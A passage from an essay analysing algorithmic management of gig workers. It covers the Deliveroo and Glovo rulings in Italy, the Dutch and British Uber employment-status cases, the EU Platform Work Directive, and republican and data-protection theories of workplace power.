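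Deliveroo's own witness weakened its defence by saying that the company corrected a rider's statistics when an accident stopped him working or the app crashed. The company could therefore have allowed for strikes and illness too, and had chosen not to. Deliveroo also argued that the ranking helped riders as a whole by encouraging them to give up shifts that others could use. This is a reasonable aim, and the judge did not condemn the ranking itself. She objected that riders had no way to excuse an absence for a legally protected reason.

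The unions won in Bologna without learning how the software calculated the statistics. In an Italian discrimination case, claimants need only show facts that make discrimination likely, and the company must then prove that there was none, so Deliveroo's failure to fully explain the calculation counted against it. At that time, drivers in Amsterdam were still trying to show that Uber's and Ola's systems affected them enough to entitle them to an explanation.

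The court awarded the unions €50,000 for the harm to the interests they represent, and individual riders nothing. It also ordered Deliveroo to publish the ruling on its website and an extract in the newspaper *La Repubblica*. The judge did not order Deliveroo to change the system, because the company had stopped using the statistics on 2 November 2020, during the case. A spokesperson called the system a "historic optional booking model" in a statement quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Italian court rules against 'discriminatory' rider-ranking algorithm*. Fernández Sánchez's *Frank, Deliveroo's conscious algorithm* (2021) describes the ruling as the first in Europe to question how an algorithm managed workers. Its title refers to "Frank", which Deliveroo had told the court was a different program that assigned orders.

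The ruling did not require other companies to change their systems. In November 2023 a court in Palermo held that three of the four criteria in Glovo's excellence score were discriminatory: orders delivered, work at busy times and missed shifts. In Florence these three criteria had made up 67% of the score. The Palermo court ordered Foodinho to draw up a plan to remove the effects of the discrimination.

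### Harm to a group

Suppose a striking rider in Bologna had used his individual data rights instead. If he asked for his data, he would learn that his reliability score had dropped because he missed a shift on Friday. He did miss it, so there would be nothing to correct. He could ask for a person to review the ranking, but he would have to tell the company that he had been on strike, and every other striker would have to do the same.

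The riders who decided not to strike would have even less to complain about. A union official told the court that riders were reluctant to strike because they expected to lose future work as well as the day's pay. A rider who went to work for that reason kept a perfect record. No one misused his data or lowered his score, yet he lost the chance to strike, and so did the colleagues who needed him to join.

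Under data protection law, Deliveroo's indifference to why riders were absent could even look like a virtue. The GDPR requires companies to collect no more data than they need and gives special protection to data that reveal trade union membership. If Deliveroo had asked every absent rider for a reason, it could have compiled something close to a list of union supporters. The safest solution for strikers was to stop absences from affecting who booked first, as happened when Deliveroo stopped using the statistics. That change limits the company's power without requiring more data.

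The best defence of data protection is that a regulator can act without waiting for riders to complain. The Garante opened its 2022 investigation on its own initiative, and its inspectors could read the company's database. Foodinho had said that it never deactivated riders for turning down orders, but staff had recorded "reassignments", the term for handing an order back, as a reason for deactivation. A court that heard only witnesses might never have found those records. A 2019 Italian law forbids platforms to exclude riders or cut their work because they refuse jobs, and the Garante treated the breach of that law as unlawful data processing.

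The Progressive Post's *Reclaiming workers' rights in the age of AI* goes further by proposing collective data rights for groups of workers. These would help a union obtain evidence without relying on each rider to ask for it. The union would still need a rule that the evidence could show the company had broken. That rule came from labour law in the Glovo case and from equality law in Bologna. Without a law against penalising refusals, the log kept by Foodinho's staff, however accurate, would not have shown that the company had broken the law.

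On the power-based account, a strike is one of the few means riders have of controlling the company, so a penalty for striking both reduces their hours and weakens their check on every other decision the company makes. This harm fits awkwardly into equality law, which has to treat a strike as the expression of a personal belief. But a rider may have no view about unions and strike only because he wants another euro per delivery.

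The power-based account explains the rest of the ruling less well. Deliveroo had the same power over a rider with a sick child as over one who overslept, yet most people would think it worse to penalise the first. Equality law explains the difference by comparing how the rule affects the two riders. But it doesn't protect the rider who overslept, who could still drop into the last group and find only an hour or two left to book. Whether other employment rules would protect him depends on whether the law treats him as an employee. The judge did not have to settle that question, because Italian law extends its protection against discrimination to self-employed riders.

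## Whether Uber drivers work under its authority

Under Dutch law, an employment contract has four elements: work, pay, a certain duration, and a relationship of authority between the parties. Seghrouchni (2021), in *Het arbeidsrechtelijk lot van de Uberchauffeur*, notes that most disputes concern authority, because it distinguishes employment from other contracts for work, such as hiring a self-employed plumber. Lawsuits over employment status are therefore a legal test of the power-based account, since judges have to decide whether a company that manages people through an app has power over them, whatever it does with their data.

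### Authority through an app

FNV, a Dutch trade union federation, sued Uber in 2020 to make it apply the taxi industry's collective agreement, which sets pay and conditions for employees. Uber refused because it regarded its drivers as entrepreneurs, who under its terms decided whether, when and where to use the app. On 13 September 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ruled for FNV. It found a "modern relationship of authority", in which, according to the Dutch legal news site Advocatie, control has become more indirect and often digital. Drivers could join only through the app, on terms they could not negotiate and Uber could change on its own, and Uber's algorithm distributed the trips.

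Uber mostly influenced drivers by making some choices more rewarding than others, rather than by giving orders as a traditional boss does. Drivers with a passenger rating of at least 4.85 out of 5, few cancellations and enough trips could reach gold, platinum or diamond status, which gave them advantages in getting trips. The court held that such incentives also direct people, finding that the algorithm had "a financial incentive and a disciplining and instructive effect" (quoted in Toh, 2021, *Another win for workers*).

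Toh adds that fewer than 300 of about 4,000 Dutch drivers had such a status, so it is weak evidence of control over the rest, unless many were trying to earn it. Other rules applied to all drivers. According to the facts in *ECLI:NL:HR:2025:319* (2025), a later ruling in the same case by the Hoge Raad, the Dutch Supreme Court, Uber could block a driver who cancelled more than 20% of the trips he had accepted. Uber also decided fare disputes and could deduct passenger refunds from the driver's pay.

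The District Court also objected that Uber could "turn the knobs of the app" whenever it liked. This is close to Philip Pettit's view of domination, since the court counted Uber's ability to change the settings as well as the changes it had made. It ordered Uber to apply the collective agreement and to pay FNV €50,000. Uber appealed, and in 2022 judges suspended the ruling until the appeal ended.

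### The driver as entrepreneur

The Supreme Court's 2023 Deliveroo judgment, issued before the Amsterdam Court of Appeal heard the case, listed nine factors for deciding who is an employee. Eight concern the job itself, including who sets the hours, how the company calculates pay, whether the worker is part of its organisation, and whether he takes commercial risk. The ninth is whether he behaves like an entrepreneur more generally, for example by building a reputation, finding customers and working for several clients.

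In October 2023 the Court of Appeal found that the first eight factors pointed, on balance, towards employment. But several drivers had joined the case on Uber's side, and nobody disputed that they were entrepreneurs. If the ninth factor, entrepreneurship, could outweigh the others, two people doing identical work for Uber might have a different status, which the court called "very undesirable". To avoid this, it suggested counting only entrepreneurship within the relationship with Uber, such as a share in Uber's profits or losses, and ignoring a driver's other customers.

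The Court of Appeal asked the Supreme Court whether it could read the factor this way. Ruth de Bock, the Supreme Court's Advocate General and an independent legal adviser, also thought personal entrepreneurship should carry little weight. She recommended considering it only if the other factors gave no clear answer, as HeadFirst's *Ruling in FNV Uber case important for freelancers and clients* reports. The Supreme Court disagreed in February 2025, ruling that no factor ranks above another, that facts outside the relationship with Uber count, and that people doing the same work for the same company can therefore differ in status.

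The Court of Appeal applied this answer on 27 January 2026 and refused to declare all Uber drivers employees. Eurofound's *Uber ruling* (2026) lists the deciding factors for the drivers who had sided with Uber: they had invested in their own cars, chose their hours, could turn down trips and bore financial risks. The court also noted that many drivers used several apps. act legal's *Uber drivers are not automatically employees* adds that the court took into account that taxi drivers have traditionally been self-employed. Bastiaansen and Bruccoleri report that a French court reached a similar result in July 2025.

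Only some of these criteria concern authority. A driver who can refuse a trip or stay at home is less subject to Uber's direction. But buying a car or bearing the risk of illness does not reduce Uber's control over fares, ratings and access to the app. WageIndicator's *Legal rights and the labour market in the Dutch context* notes that a large investment can make a driver more dependent. A driver with four years of car payments left needs trips more than one who can return a leased car next month.

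Investment also helps explain why the same court decided differently about Temper, a Dutch app through which people take shifts at other companies. In June 2026 the court classified these people as temporary agency workers. According to Loyens & Loeff's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal*, the court observed that they generally made no significant investments and that their pay did not suggest genuine entrepreneurship. Having a VAT number did not make them self-employed.

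### The British judgment

The UK Supreme Court had faced much the same question in *Uber BV and others v Aslam and others* (2021). The drivers claimed to be "workers", a category in British law between employment and self-employment that brings the minimum wage and paid holiday but not protection against unfair dismissal. The court decided unanimously in their favour. Foot Anstey's *Supreme Court confirms Uber drivers were workers* explains that the court saw the law as protecting people who are subordinate to and dependent on someone else for their work, and treated control as the test of both subordination and dependence.

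Stevens & Bolton's *Landmark ruling for gig economy* lists five features of Uber's control that influenced the judges. Uber set the fares, dictated the terms, penalised drivers who turned down too many trips, managed them through ratings and kept their contact with passengers to a minimum. The Amsterdam District Court listed many of the same features seven months later. The British drivers also owned or leased their cars and chose when to work, but the judges still rejected Uber's argument.

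The British court could accept that drivers were free to stay away and still find that they were workers, because it looked at the hours they spent on the app. CMS's *The Supreme Court rules that Uber drivers are workers* (2021) reports that a driver is a worker whenever he has the app on, is in the area where he may work, and is ready to accept trips. Uber's authority ends when he switches the app off. The Dutch court instead divided drivers into entrepreneurs and those who may be employees, and a driver stays in the same group all day. The British approach fits software better because the app applies the same rules to a driver whenever he logs in, whatever he does on other days.

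The British court also had an easier choice, since it could give drivers some protections without giving them all of them. WageIndicator describes Dutch employment status as all or nothing, so a Dutch judge who thinks that a prosperous driver with three apps and private clients does not need sick pay cannot give him a lesser status instead.

### What employees get in return

An employment contract rarely lists every task, so the law gives the employer a managerial prerogative to decide what the employee does next and how. Courts that find authority let the company keep it but attach duties to it. Dutch employees have unemployment and sickness insurance, pensions, protection against dismissal, and collective agreements. Koot adds in *The Uber puzzle* that a driver who won employee status could claim back pay and holiday allowance.

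Of these protections, the pay floor affects an app most directly. Suppose a driver is logged in for ten hours, spends six of them on trips and earns £108. If the floor is £13 an hour and waiting counts as work, she is due £130, so the company owes her another £22. If it then recruits so many drivers that she spends only five hours on trips and earns £90, it owes her £40. Because the company pays for her longer wait, it has a reason to stop recruiting. If only time on trips counts, she is due £78 on the first day and £65 on the second, and the company owes her nothing extra because she earned more than that on both days. Uber reclassified its British drivers as workers in March 2021, but Toh reported in September that year that drivers were back before the employment tribunal because Uber was not complying on the minimum wage.

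The pay floor limits the company's power over a driver's income but leaves it in charge of the app. Dismissal rules go further because they require the employer to give a reason that a judge can reject, which makes its power less arbitrary on Frank Lovett's definition. Collective bargaining comes closest to what Pettit requires because it gives employees some control over the terms themselves.

Employment may also increase an employer's power, because an employer can set shifts and require people to take the work they are given. Some drivers supported Uber because they did not want that. A republican has to take their preference seriously, since a driver who can turn off the app at four to collect her children has control over her hours that many employees lack. But Uber could offer employees flexible hours, so it is partly responsible for making drivers choose between flexibility and protection.

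### Leaving and having a say

Many republicans think that employees remain dominated even with these protections. In the Princeton lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government*, Anderson (2015) compares the firm to a government whose subjects have no vote. Maden (2026) quotes Anderson's claim that American bosses "don't merely govern workers; they dominate them". In a preface to EPI's *Understanding the claims about labor markets in debates on 'Private Government'*, Anderson blames US law for giving employers almost unaccountable power, even over what their staff do off duty. The charge is weaker against European employers, who cannot dismiss people as freely.

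The American political theorist Alex Gourevitch revives the labour republicans' broader complaint about wage work, that even a worker who can leave any particular boss must still work for some boss. Protection against dismissal does not change that.

One reply is that workers need only be able to leave without losing much. The economist Albert Hirschman called this "exit" and distinguished it from "voice", which means staying and trying to change how the organisation works. Robert Taylor's case for competitive markets and a basic income relies on exit, because an employer cannot do much to someone who can easily quit. Other republicans, such as Nien-hê Hsieh, put more weight on voice, through tribunals, seats on company boards, and a right to demand reasons for managers' decisions. The two can support each other, since a manager has more reason to listen to someone who might leave.

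Capasso (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work*, reports Gourevitch's objection that a basic income would not replace the colleagues or satisfying work that people also lose when they quit. Nor would it help much in small everyday disagreements, such as one over a changed shift, when nobody wants to resign. This is a good objection to relying only on workers' ability to quit. It is weaker against a scheme that also gives workers a say, because a works council can deal with shifts.

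Capasso argues that AI weakens both protections. Exit becomes harder because applicants must get past automated screening. Some people with non-Western names alter them on applications, and others rewrite their profiles to match what they think the software wants. A worker who gets through may find that her next employer manages people in much the same way, so changing jobs has not freed her from domination. When AI changes the job itself, for example when robots take over quality checks and machine operators become supervisors, workers may also have to pay for retraining before they can move.

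Some of this is older than AI, since clerks rejected applicants for their names long before they had software. The argument is most convincing where software adds a harm of its own. If many employers buy the same screening program, an applicant whom it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. A driver who leaves an app also loses the ratings that helped her get work. Data law offers a partial remedy for that loss, because people can use the right to data portability to take their records elsewhere. WageIndicator's author founded GigCV, a digital CV that lets platform workers do this.

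Capasso's main example concerning voice is Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna, which lowered the scores of riders who went on strike. Capasso writes that the algorithm stayed the same after the unions won, though Deliveroo had already dropped those scores by then. The example still shows that software can penalize protest without any manager deciding to punish protesters. When an employer rents software from a supplier, the manager who hears a complaint may not know how the system works. Data protection impact assessments, which the employer writes, can become a formality.

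Capasso describes couriers who get around the system by riding slowly to avoid distant orders, hiding their GPS position, and sharing what they learn about how booking works. These tactics may improve a courier's evening but do not change the rules, so Capasso wants workers to take part in decisions about software before an employer introduces it. The paper gives good reasons to expect AI to weaken exit and voice. However, it relies on cases and other scholars' research, and does not measure whether people under algorithmic management quit or organise less than comparable workers, so it does not show how large the effect is.

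Singer (2017), in *Book Review*, asked whether the gig economy needs new concepts beyond Anderson's picture of the firm as a government. Uber's drivers show why it might. Most employees could at least demand a vote in the government of their workplace. Self-employed drivers are officially outside that government, so they have no works council to join, and they may break competition law if they agree on a minimum price. A finding that drivers are self-employed can therefore take away their collective voice on the ground that they don't need one.

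### Two drivers with the same software

One Uber driver in Amsterdam might own his taxi, drive for a rival app at weekends and have regular customers of his own, while another rents a car and works only for Uber, 50 hours a week. The app uses the same rules to offer them trips, price those trips and record their cancellations. After the 2026 ruling, the first driver is probably self-employed, and the second might be an employee if she could prove enough about her circumstances.

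The drivers should arguably be treated differently, because the first could lose his Uber account and still pay his rent. The 2026 judgment at least makes dependence relevant, unlike the data-protection claims against Uber. FNV told reporters it had expected the court to classify drivers who work exclusively for Uber as employees, which would have separated them from drivers who also work elsewhere.

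The court did not draw this distinction because it had too little concrete information about individual drivers or clearly defined groups. The second driver would therefore have to sue individually, against a company that has spent more than five years on this case, and any status she won would apply only to her. She could request Uber's records of her hours and trips under the GDPR, but they would not show whether she had other work. Most drivers in her position will not sue, and without a judgment Uber has no reason to treat them differently from the man who uses the app on weekends.

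In 2021 the District Court examined the ranking system, the pricing and the power to change the settings, and found authority there. By 2026 that examination of the rules had disappeared, and WageIndicator was surprised by how little the judge's explanation dealt with the role of technology. The Court of Appeal had not withdrawn its 2023 finding that the first eight factors favoured employment, but once the drivers' own businesses outweighed those factors, nobody had to decide whether Uber should be able to block people for cancelling or change their terms overnight. Both drivers are subject to those rules, and although the first has less to lose by them, he has no more say in them than she does.

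Data protection law does better on this point because it applies whatever kind of contract a person has, so WIE International could bring its pay case for casual and full-time drivers alike. A court could order Uber to change its pricing for all of them without deciding who is an entrepreneur. But such an order would not give any of them sick pay, a minimum income or a reason that a judge could test before Uber ended the relationship.

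Dutch News' *Uber drivers may or may not be employees, appeal court rules* (2026) quotes Uber's regional director, Maurits Schönfeld, calling the judgment "a great victory for drivers". FNV was considering an appeal to the Supreme Court. Three days after the ruling, the parties forming a new Dutch government presented their coalition agreement. According to A&O Shearman's *NL Employment Know-How Update* (2026), they dropped a plan to clarify in law who counts as an employee but kept a presumption of employment, which would make it easier for the second driver to bring her case.

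## The EU's Platform Work Directive

An Uber driver in Amsterdam who wants sick pay has to show that she is an employee, and to find out how Uber prices her trips she has to rely on data protection law. *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, deals with both matters in one law. The EU adopted it in October 2024 and gave member states until 2 December 2026 to write it into their own law. It covers companies that organise paid work at customers' request, at least partly through an app or website, and use automated systems to monitor workers or to make or support decisions about them.

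The European Union based the directive on two articles of its treaty, one on working conditions and one on data protection. The labour rights go only to people who are employees in practice, whatever their contracts say. The rules on algorithmic management mostly cover everyone who works through a platform, because the EU treats them as protection of personal data. Some of these rules have little to do with data, such as the rule that only a human may decide to close a worker's account. Self-employed couriers benefit from that rule because legislators placed it in this part of the directive.

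### Limits on what platforms may know

Article 7 bans certain uses of personal data. A platform may not use automated systems to process data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or collect data about her while she is neither working nor offering to work. It may not use her data to predict whether she will strike, or to infer her health, religion, ethnic origin or union membership. It may not identify her by searching a database of faces or fingerprints. These bans apply even if the worker consents, which makes sense because workers can hardly refuse.

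Some of the bans limit a platform's power over workers as well as its use of their data. A platform that is not allowed to predict who will strike cannot drop those people from the schedule beforehand. But Article 7 would not have banned Deliveroo's ranking in Bologna, because that software only counted missed shifts and made no predictions.

Dubal's *Data Laws at Work* finds two gaps in Article 7. First, its bans apply to personal data, so a platform might group workers who behave alike and make predictions about the group instead. Second, the article still allows a platform to compare a selfie with the worker's own stored photograph, although facial recognition makes more mistakes with people of colour, who can lose their accounts as a result. The first gap may be narrower than Dubal fears, because a platform has to link a worker's account to a group before it can treat her differently,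 and that link is information about her. The second gap is real, though other laws may close it, as the Garante's order against Glovo showed.

Under the GDPR, companies must seek workers' views on an impact assessment where appropriate, whereas Article 8 of the Directive requires platforms to do so and to give the assessment to workers' representatives. Under Article 9, a platform must tell each worker by her first working day, without being asked, which main parameters its systems use, how much weight each has, and on what grounds it blocks accounts or refuses pay. Ola's list of factors for allocating trips would not meet this standard because it gave no weights. The platform must also tell workers about changes that affect their working conditions before making them. This partly addresses the complaint that companies change the rules once drivers understand them, since a platform must announce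 a new rule but may still adopt it.

These duties also apply to systems that support a human decision, so a platform cannot avoid them by having an employee sign off on the system's recommendation. Metikoš had criticised the Amsterdam appeal court for excluding such systems from the right to an explanation. Article 9 also entitles workers to take their ratings and reviews elsewhere. This data right can reduce a platform's power, because a driver with thousands of good reviews loses less by leaving if a rival app will accept them.

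### Limits on what platforms may do

Under Article 10, a human must make any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account, and any other decision that causes her equal harm. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, this rule has no exception for contracts or consent. A platform that suspects a driver of fraud at night must therefore have someone on duty to decide or leave the account open. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of these were later cleared of wrongdoing. These are the workers' own reports, but they suggest that human review beforehand could have prevented many of the deactivations.

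The article sets few requirements for what the person who closes an account must do before deciding. Employees who oversee the system as a whole must have the competence, training and authority to override the software, and the article protects them from dismissal for doing that job. Such protection is rare in data law, and it partly answers the objection that a company controls its own reviewers. But the article does not extend these requirements and protections to the person who closes the account, so judges may have to decide, as the Amsterdam Court of Appeal did, whether the human had any influence on the result.

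Platforms must also evaluate the effects of automated decisions at least every two years, with workers' representatives taking part. If a platform finds a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, it must prevent such decisions in future, if necessary by changing the system or switching it off.

Article 11 lets a worker ask for an explanation of any decision that software made or supported, and speak to a contact person with authority to clarify it. If the platform blocks her account or refuses to pay her, it must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. She can request a review, and the platform has two weeks to reply. It must correct an unlawful decision within two weeks of making it, or offer compensation if it no longer can. The deadline for correction can pass before the platform has to reply. If a platform blocks a courier on 1 March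 and she requests a review on 10 March, it may reply as late as 24 March, nine days after the deadline for correcting the block.

The company conducts the review itself, although workers can take a dispute to a court or another impartial body. Article 11 also excludes "business users", which a 2019 EU regulation on online intermediaries defines as people who use such services to offer goods or services to consumers as part of their own trade. If a court classified a self-employed driver as a business user, he would lose the review that an employed driver has.

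Article 12 comes closest to limiting platforms' power as such. It forbids platforms to use automated systems in ways that put "undue pressure" on workers or endanger their health, whatever data the systems use. Simet and Bacciarelli report that drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch that they had accepted unsafe rides because refusing could lower their ratings. Employed drivers could argue that this is undue pressure, but Article 12 does not cover self-employed drivers, who face the same pressure.

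Under Article 13, platforms must consult employees' representatives before they introduce an automated system or change it substantially. The representatives can bring in an expert, and a platform with more than 250 workers in the country must pay the expert's fee if it is proportionate. Consultation is an exchange of views, so the company may go ahead despite objections. The Italian rule on monitoring equipment is stricter, because the employer needs the union representatives' agreement or an inspector's permission. The directive gives representatives of self-employed workers fewer rights than employees' representatives. They can read assessments and request reviews, but only to protect the workers' personal data.

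All platforms must give workers a private channel for contacting each other and their representatives, and may not monitor it. On the domination account, this may matter more than many of the duties to give workers information, because workers who meet only through an app need a way to organise before they can bargain.

The driver whose evening trip home fell from €8 to €6 would gain only a little from these rules, even if she were an employee. Article 7 does not forbid the cut, because her willingness to accept low pay is not one of the subjects it protects. The platform has to tell her that her past answers affect her pay, and she can ask for an explanation. It should also have consulted her representatives before introducing such pricing. A human need not approve the cut, because losing €2 is much less harmful than losing her account. The platform may keep offering her €6 unless she can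 show undue pressure or that her pay is below the legal minimum.

### The presumption of employment

Articles 4 to 6 of the directive deal with employment status. If the facts show that a platform directs and controls someone's work, as national law understands those terms, the law must presume that the person is an employee unless the platform proves otherwise. Courts must look mainly at how the work is actually done, including the use of automated systems. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal hardly discussed the use of such systems in its 2026 judgment on Uber.

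That court refused to classify all Uber drivers as employees partly because it knew too little about individual drivers. Under the presumption, missing information would count against Uber instead. Once a driver who works 50 hours a week for Uber had shown direction and control, Uber would have to find evidence that she had other clients or ran a business of her own. The presumption would help her a good deal in court, but it would not change the definition of an employee, which remains a matter of national law. A Dutch court could still weigh entrepreneurship against Uber's control through the app.

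The presumption need not apply in tax, criminal or social security cases. For existing contracts it counts only from 2 December 2026, so it will not by itself win drivers back pay for earlier years. Employee status also does little for a courier whose employer is a small intermediary while the platform runs the app. Article 3 requires equal protection for people who work for a platform through a subcontractor, but leaves the method to each country. Subcontracting is common enough in German food delivery that *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) supports banning it there.

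### After the deadline

A directive binds governments, and a worker generally cannot enforce it against a private company until her country has passed a law implementing it. According to the Hungarian news report *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre* (Haász, 2026), only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. About ten other member states had finished consultations or published plans. Malta and Cyprus already had laws that give platform workers employment status, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive.

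The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli wrote that eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft, and that France's labour minister had said France would be late. They cite a survey of about 1,000 platform workers in Paris and Bordeaux who earned less than €4 an hour after expenses, roughly a third of the French minimum wage. Such workers need the presumption of employment most, because the minimum wage applies to them only if they are employees.

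The German government was drafting its law to transpose the directive in May. In the autumn the Bundesrat, the chamber that represents the federal states, passed a non-binding resolution asking the government to make delivery platforms employ their couriers directly (Angene, 2026, *Germany moves forward on transposing the Platform Work Directive (update)*). In Greece, fourteen delivery workers' unions asked for stronger protection than the government was preparing (Simits, 2026, *Delivery workers demand stronger protections*).

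On the day of the deadline the Commission urged governments to act "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). It can take late countries to the EU's highest court, but the fines are modest for a state. In 2025 Germany had to pay €34 million for its delay in implementing a directive on whistle-blowers, about a twenty-fourth of what the Dutch authority fined Uber. Unions also fear that some countries will use the occasion to weaken existing labour law (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026). Under Article 26 the directive is not a valid reason for doing so, but a government could give another reason.

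Enforcement will be uneven even in countries that have passed a law to implement the directive. Data protection authorities oversee the data-protection aspects of Articles 7 to 11 and can impose fines up to the GDPR's upper limit, but each country sets its own penalties for breaches of the labour rules. A platform may therefore risk a fine of 4% of its worldwide turnover if it lets software close a worker's account, and a far smaller penalty if it never consults its workers about the software.

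### Other workers and other laws

The directive does not protect warehouse packers who are ranked by software, because the warehouse does not offer their individual work to customers through an app. Dubal wrote in January 2025 that the European Commission was considering a similar law for all workers. The Commission's web page *Future of Work in Europe* lists guidance on algorithmic management, which is weaker than a law because employers may ignore it. Angene reports that the German government did not plan to extend its own law beyond platforms.

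The argument for extending the rules to other workers is that being dismissed by a program is no better for a warehouse worker than for a bicycle courier. Dubal adds that a law covering only platforms encourages companies to argue that they are not platforms. Ordinary employees already have some of the directive's protections, such as a right not to be dismissed without cause and, in many firms, a works council. They lack the bans in Article 7 and Article 10's rule that a human must make the decision to dismiss, so they rely on the GDPR and the AI Act.

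Under the AI Act of 2024, most AI systems that employers use to hire, evaluate or dismiss people count as high-risk. According to Dubal, most of the duties fall on the companies that supply the software, which must test it throughout its life for unlawful discrimination and for effects on health, safety and fundamental rights. Employers' main duty is to tell workers about the software, and Dubal points out that this notice need not explain how the system sets pay or judges performance. The duties were due to apply from August 2026, but The Next Web's *EU employment law 2026 moved the burden of proof to you* gives 2 December 2027 as the current date for recruitment and personnel systems.

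The Act treats management software as a product that may be defective. This helps against a hiring program that rejects women, but a program that reliably dismisses the slowest quarter of a workforce is not defective in that sense. Dubal asks how a supplier could test whether low and unpredictable pay makes a system unsafe, and finds no answer in the Act.

The Act also bans AI that manipulates people into harmful decisions. Dubal suggests that this might cover software used to coax self-employed drivers into accepting bad jobs, but that an employer who used it on employees could probably defend it as managerial prerogative. If so, whether the law treats a message as manipulation would depend on the recipient's employment status.

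The Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal could weaken Article 22 of the GDPR by letting companies justify a fully automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a person could have made it. Platform workers would still have the directive's rule that a human must decide whether to block or close an account, once their countries adopt it. They would lose more protection over pay, because the directive does not reserve pay decisions to humans and the claim that software may not set Uber drivers' pay rests on Article 22. Warehouse workers, whom the directive does not cover, could lose protection in both areas.

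### Dubal's case for prohibitions

Dubal thinks the directive's outright bans are its most promising part and that there are too few of them. Most of the other rules require a company to disclose or assess what it does. The directive does not define a harmful system, the company carries out the assessment itself, and outsiders cannot be sure that it has listed all its software. Dubal expects assessments to catch breaches of existing law but not algorithmic wage discrimination, which is legal in most cases if everyone earns at least the minimum wage and no protected group does worse. A company that profits from a practice also has little reason to report it as harmful.

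The directive addresses part of this criticism. Dubal writes that it does not prohibit automated decisions on termination, but Article 10 requires a human to make termination decisions. Dubal also finds no clear steps that a company must take after a bad assessment, but Article 10 requires the company to change or stop using a system that discriminates or infringes rights. The criticism still holds for pay, because drivers have no right to a predictable income, so a system that makes their income unpredictable does not infringe their rights.

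The rule that reserves some decisions for humans also covers only decisions that someone can identify. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers on sites such as Upwork and Taskrabbit who stay available for months while invitations from clients gradually stop. Search rankings and ratings affect who gets offers, and Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see the harmful decisions clearly enough to challenge them. A freelancer whom the software ranks on the ninth page of results has not been suspended, so she gets no written reasons and may never learn that she had something to contest. Under an information duty she could learn how the ranking works, but a rule against automated termination would not apply to her.

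Dubal's alternative is to regulate management software the way older law regulates wages and machinery. A minimum wage law forbids employers to pay less than a fixed amount, rather than requiring them to assess whether their pay is fair. Machine safety law likewise sets standards instead of only requiring employers to warn people about the danger. Dubal's proposed bans on software that sets wages, writes dismissal rules or dismisses people follow this model. For platforms, the directive already contains most of the ban on software that dismisses people, but neither of the other two.

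A ban on wage-setting software would have to distinguish software that applies a tariff, as Uber's once did, from software that chooses the rate, the kind Dubal objects to. Banning the second kind would protect the driver whose trip home fell from €8 to €6. It would not protect her if a human manager cut the rate for everyone, so a minimum wage or a collective agreement would still be necessary. The ban would also rule out the automatic surcharges that bring drivers to a stadium after a match, though some drivers like them. A narrower rule could let software vary pay above a minimum that the drivers had negotiated.

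### What data protection is for

Legal scholars disagree about whether data protection should serve this purpose. Orla Lynskey argues in *The Foundations of EU Data Protection Law* (2015) that it not only protects privacy but also reduces the imbalance of power between people and the organisations that hold information about them, by giving people more control over that information. On this reading, the directive makes explicit a purpose that data protection has always had, and legislators can strengthen data protection with bans, collective rights and better-funded regulators.

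Republican theories of privacy support a similar view. Andrew Roberts argues in *A Republican Account of the Value of Privacy* (2015) that people who acquire information about us can gain a dominating power over us, which is a harm even if we never find out. This fits Glovo's tracking of couriers between shifts. Bart van der Sloot, cited by Taylor in *Public Actors Without Public Values* (2021), found that the European Court of Human Rights had also shifted in surveillance cases, from asking about interference and harm to a broader concern with arbitrary power.

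These arguments are convincing when power comes from knowledge. They are less convincing about power that comes from owning the only app with enough customers, such as Uber's power to raise its commission. A data protection law broad enough to cover that power would have to cover every price a company sets.

In *The Law of Everything* (2018), Nadezhda Purtova warns that data protection law could cover too much. As software connects ever more information to people, nearly all of it may count as personal data, but companies cannot meet such demanding duties for so much information, and regulators cannot enforce them. Purtova would prefer remedies for the harms that information causes, whether or not it is personal.

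Dubal sympathizes with both sides. The essay proposes widening the legal definition of personal data to include grouped data derived from people, even where nobody can trace it to an individual, but also concludes that legislators should govern outcomes as well as data. Suppose a platform uses anonymous counts of cars to set one low fare of €6 for every driver near a stadium. The wider definition would bring the counts under data protection law, and a regulator would ask whether they were accurate and whether the platform had a legitimate purpose for them. The counts might well pass, leaving the fare unchanged. The regulator could still call the fare unfair, since the GDPR requires fair processing, but would need an idea of fair pay that the GDPR does not contain.

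Linnet Taylor, who works on technology regulation at Tilburg University, wants to start from power instead. Taylor argues that some technology companies now act on whole populations much as governments do, and that the law should hold them to a standard of non-domination. One example is Cash Paymaster Services, a firm that distributed welfare grants in South Africa. It used the data it gathered to let sister companies sell products to recipients and take payment directly from their welfare accounts. The firm kept its contract even after a court case proved corruption, because the grants depended on the firm. Taylor finds unequal power, dependence and arbitrariness in this case, the three marks of domination that Frank Lovett describes.

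The recipients had formally consented to the use of their data. Taylor takes this to show that consent proves little when people cannot do without the service. Taylor borrows the American philosopher Jean Hampton's distinction between going along with an authority because there is no reasonable alternative and endorsing it as justified. The Oxford workshop participant who had agreed to dynamic pricing because there was no other option gave the first, weaker kind of consent.

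Taylor also gives an example of data protection narrowing a debate. In 2019 the British government gave Amazon free use of health service content for its voice assistant and kept parts of the contract secret. The health department said the public interest lay mostly in the sharing of personal data, and that the hidden clauses covered "unrelated commercial issues". That answer is sufficient if the only question is what happens to personal data, but it does not explain why a company may profit from a service that taxpayers fund.

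In place of consent, Taylor proposes five questions, adapted from ones that the British politician Tony Benn put to powerful people:

- How does the company's technology affect people on a large scale?
- Does a stated purpose limit what the company does?
- Is the company accountable for those large-scale effects?
- Can the public see and contest its contracts?
- Does its involvement have a time limit?

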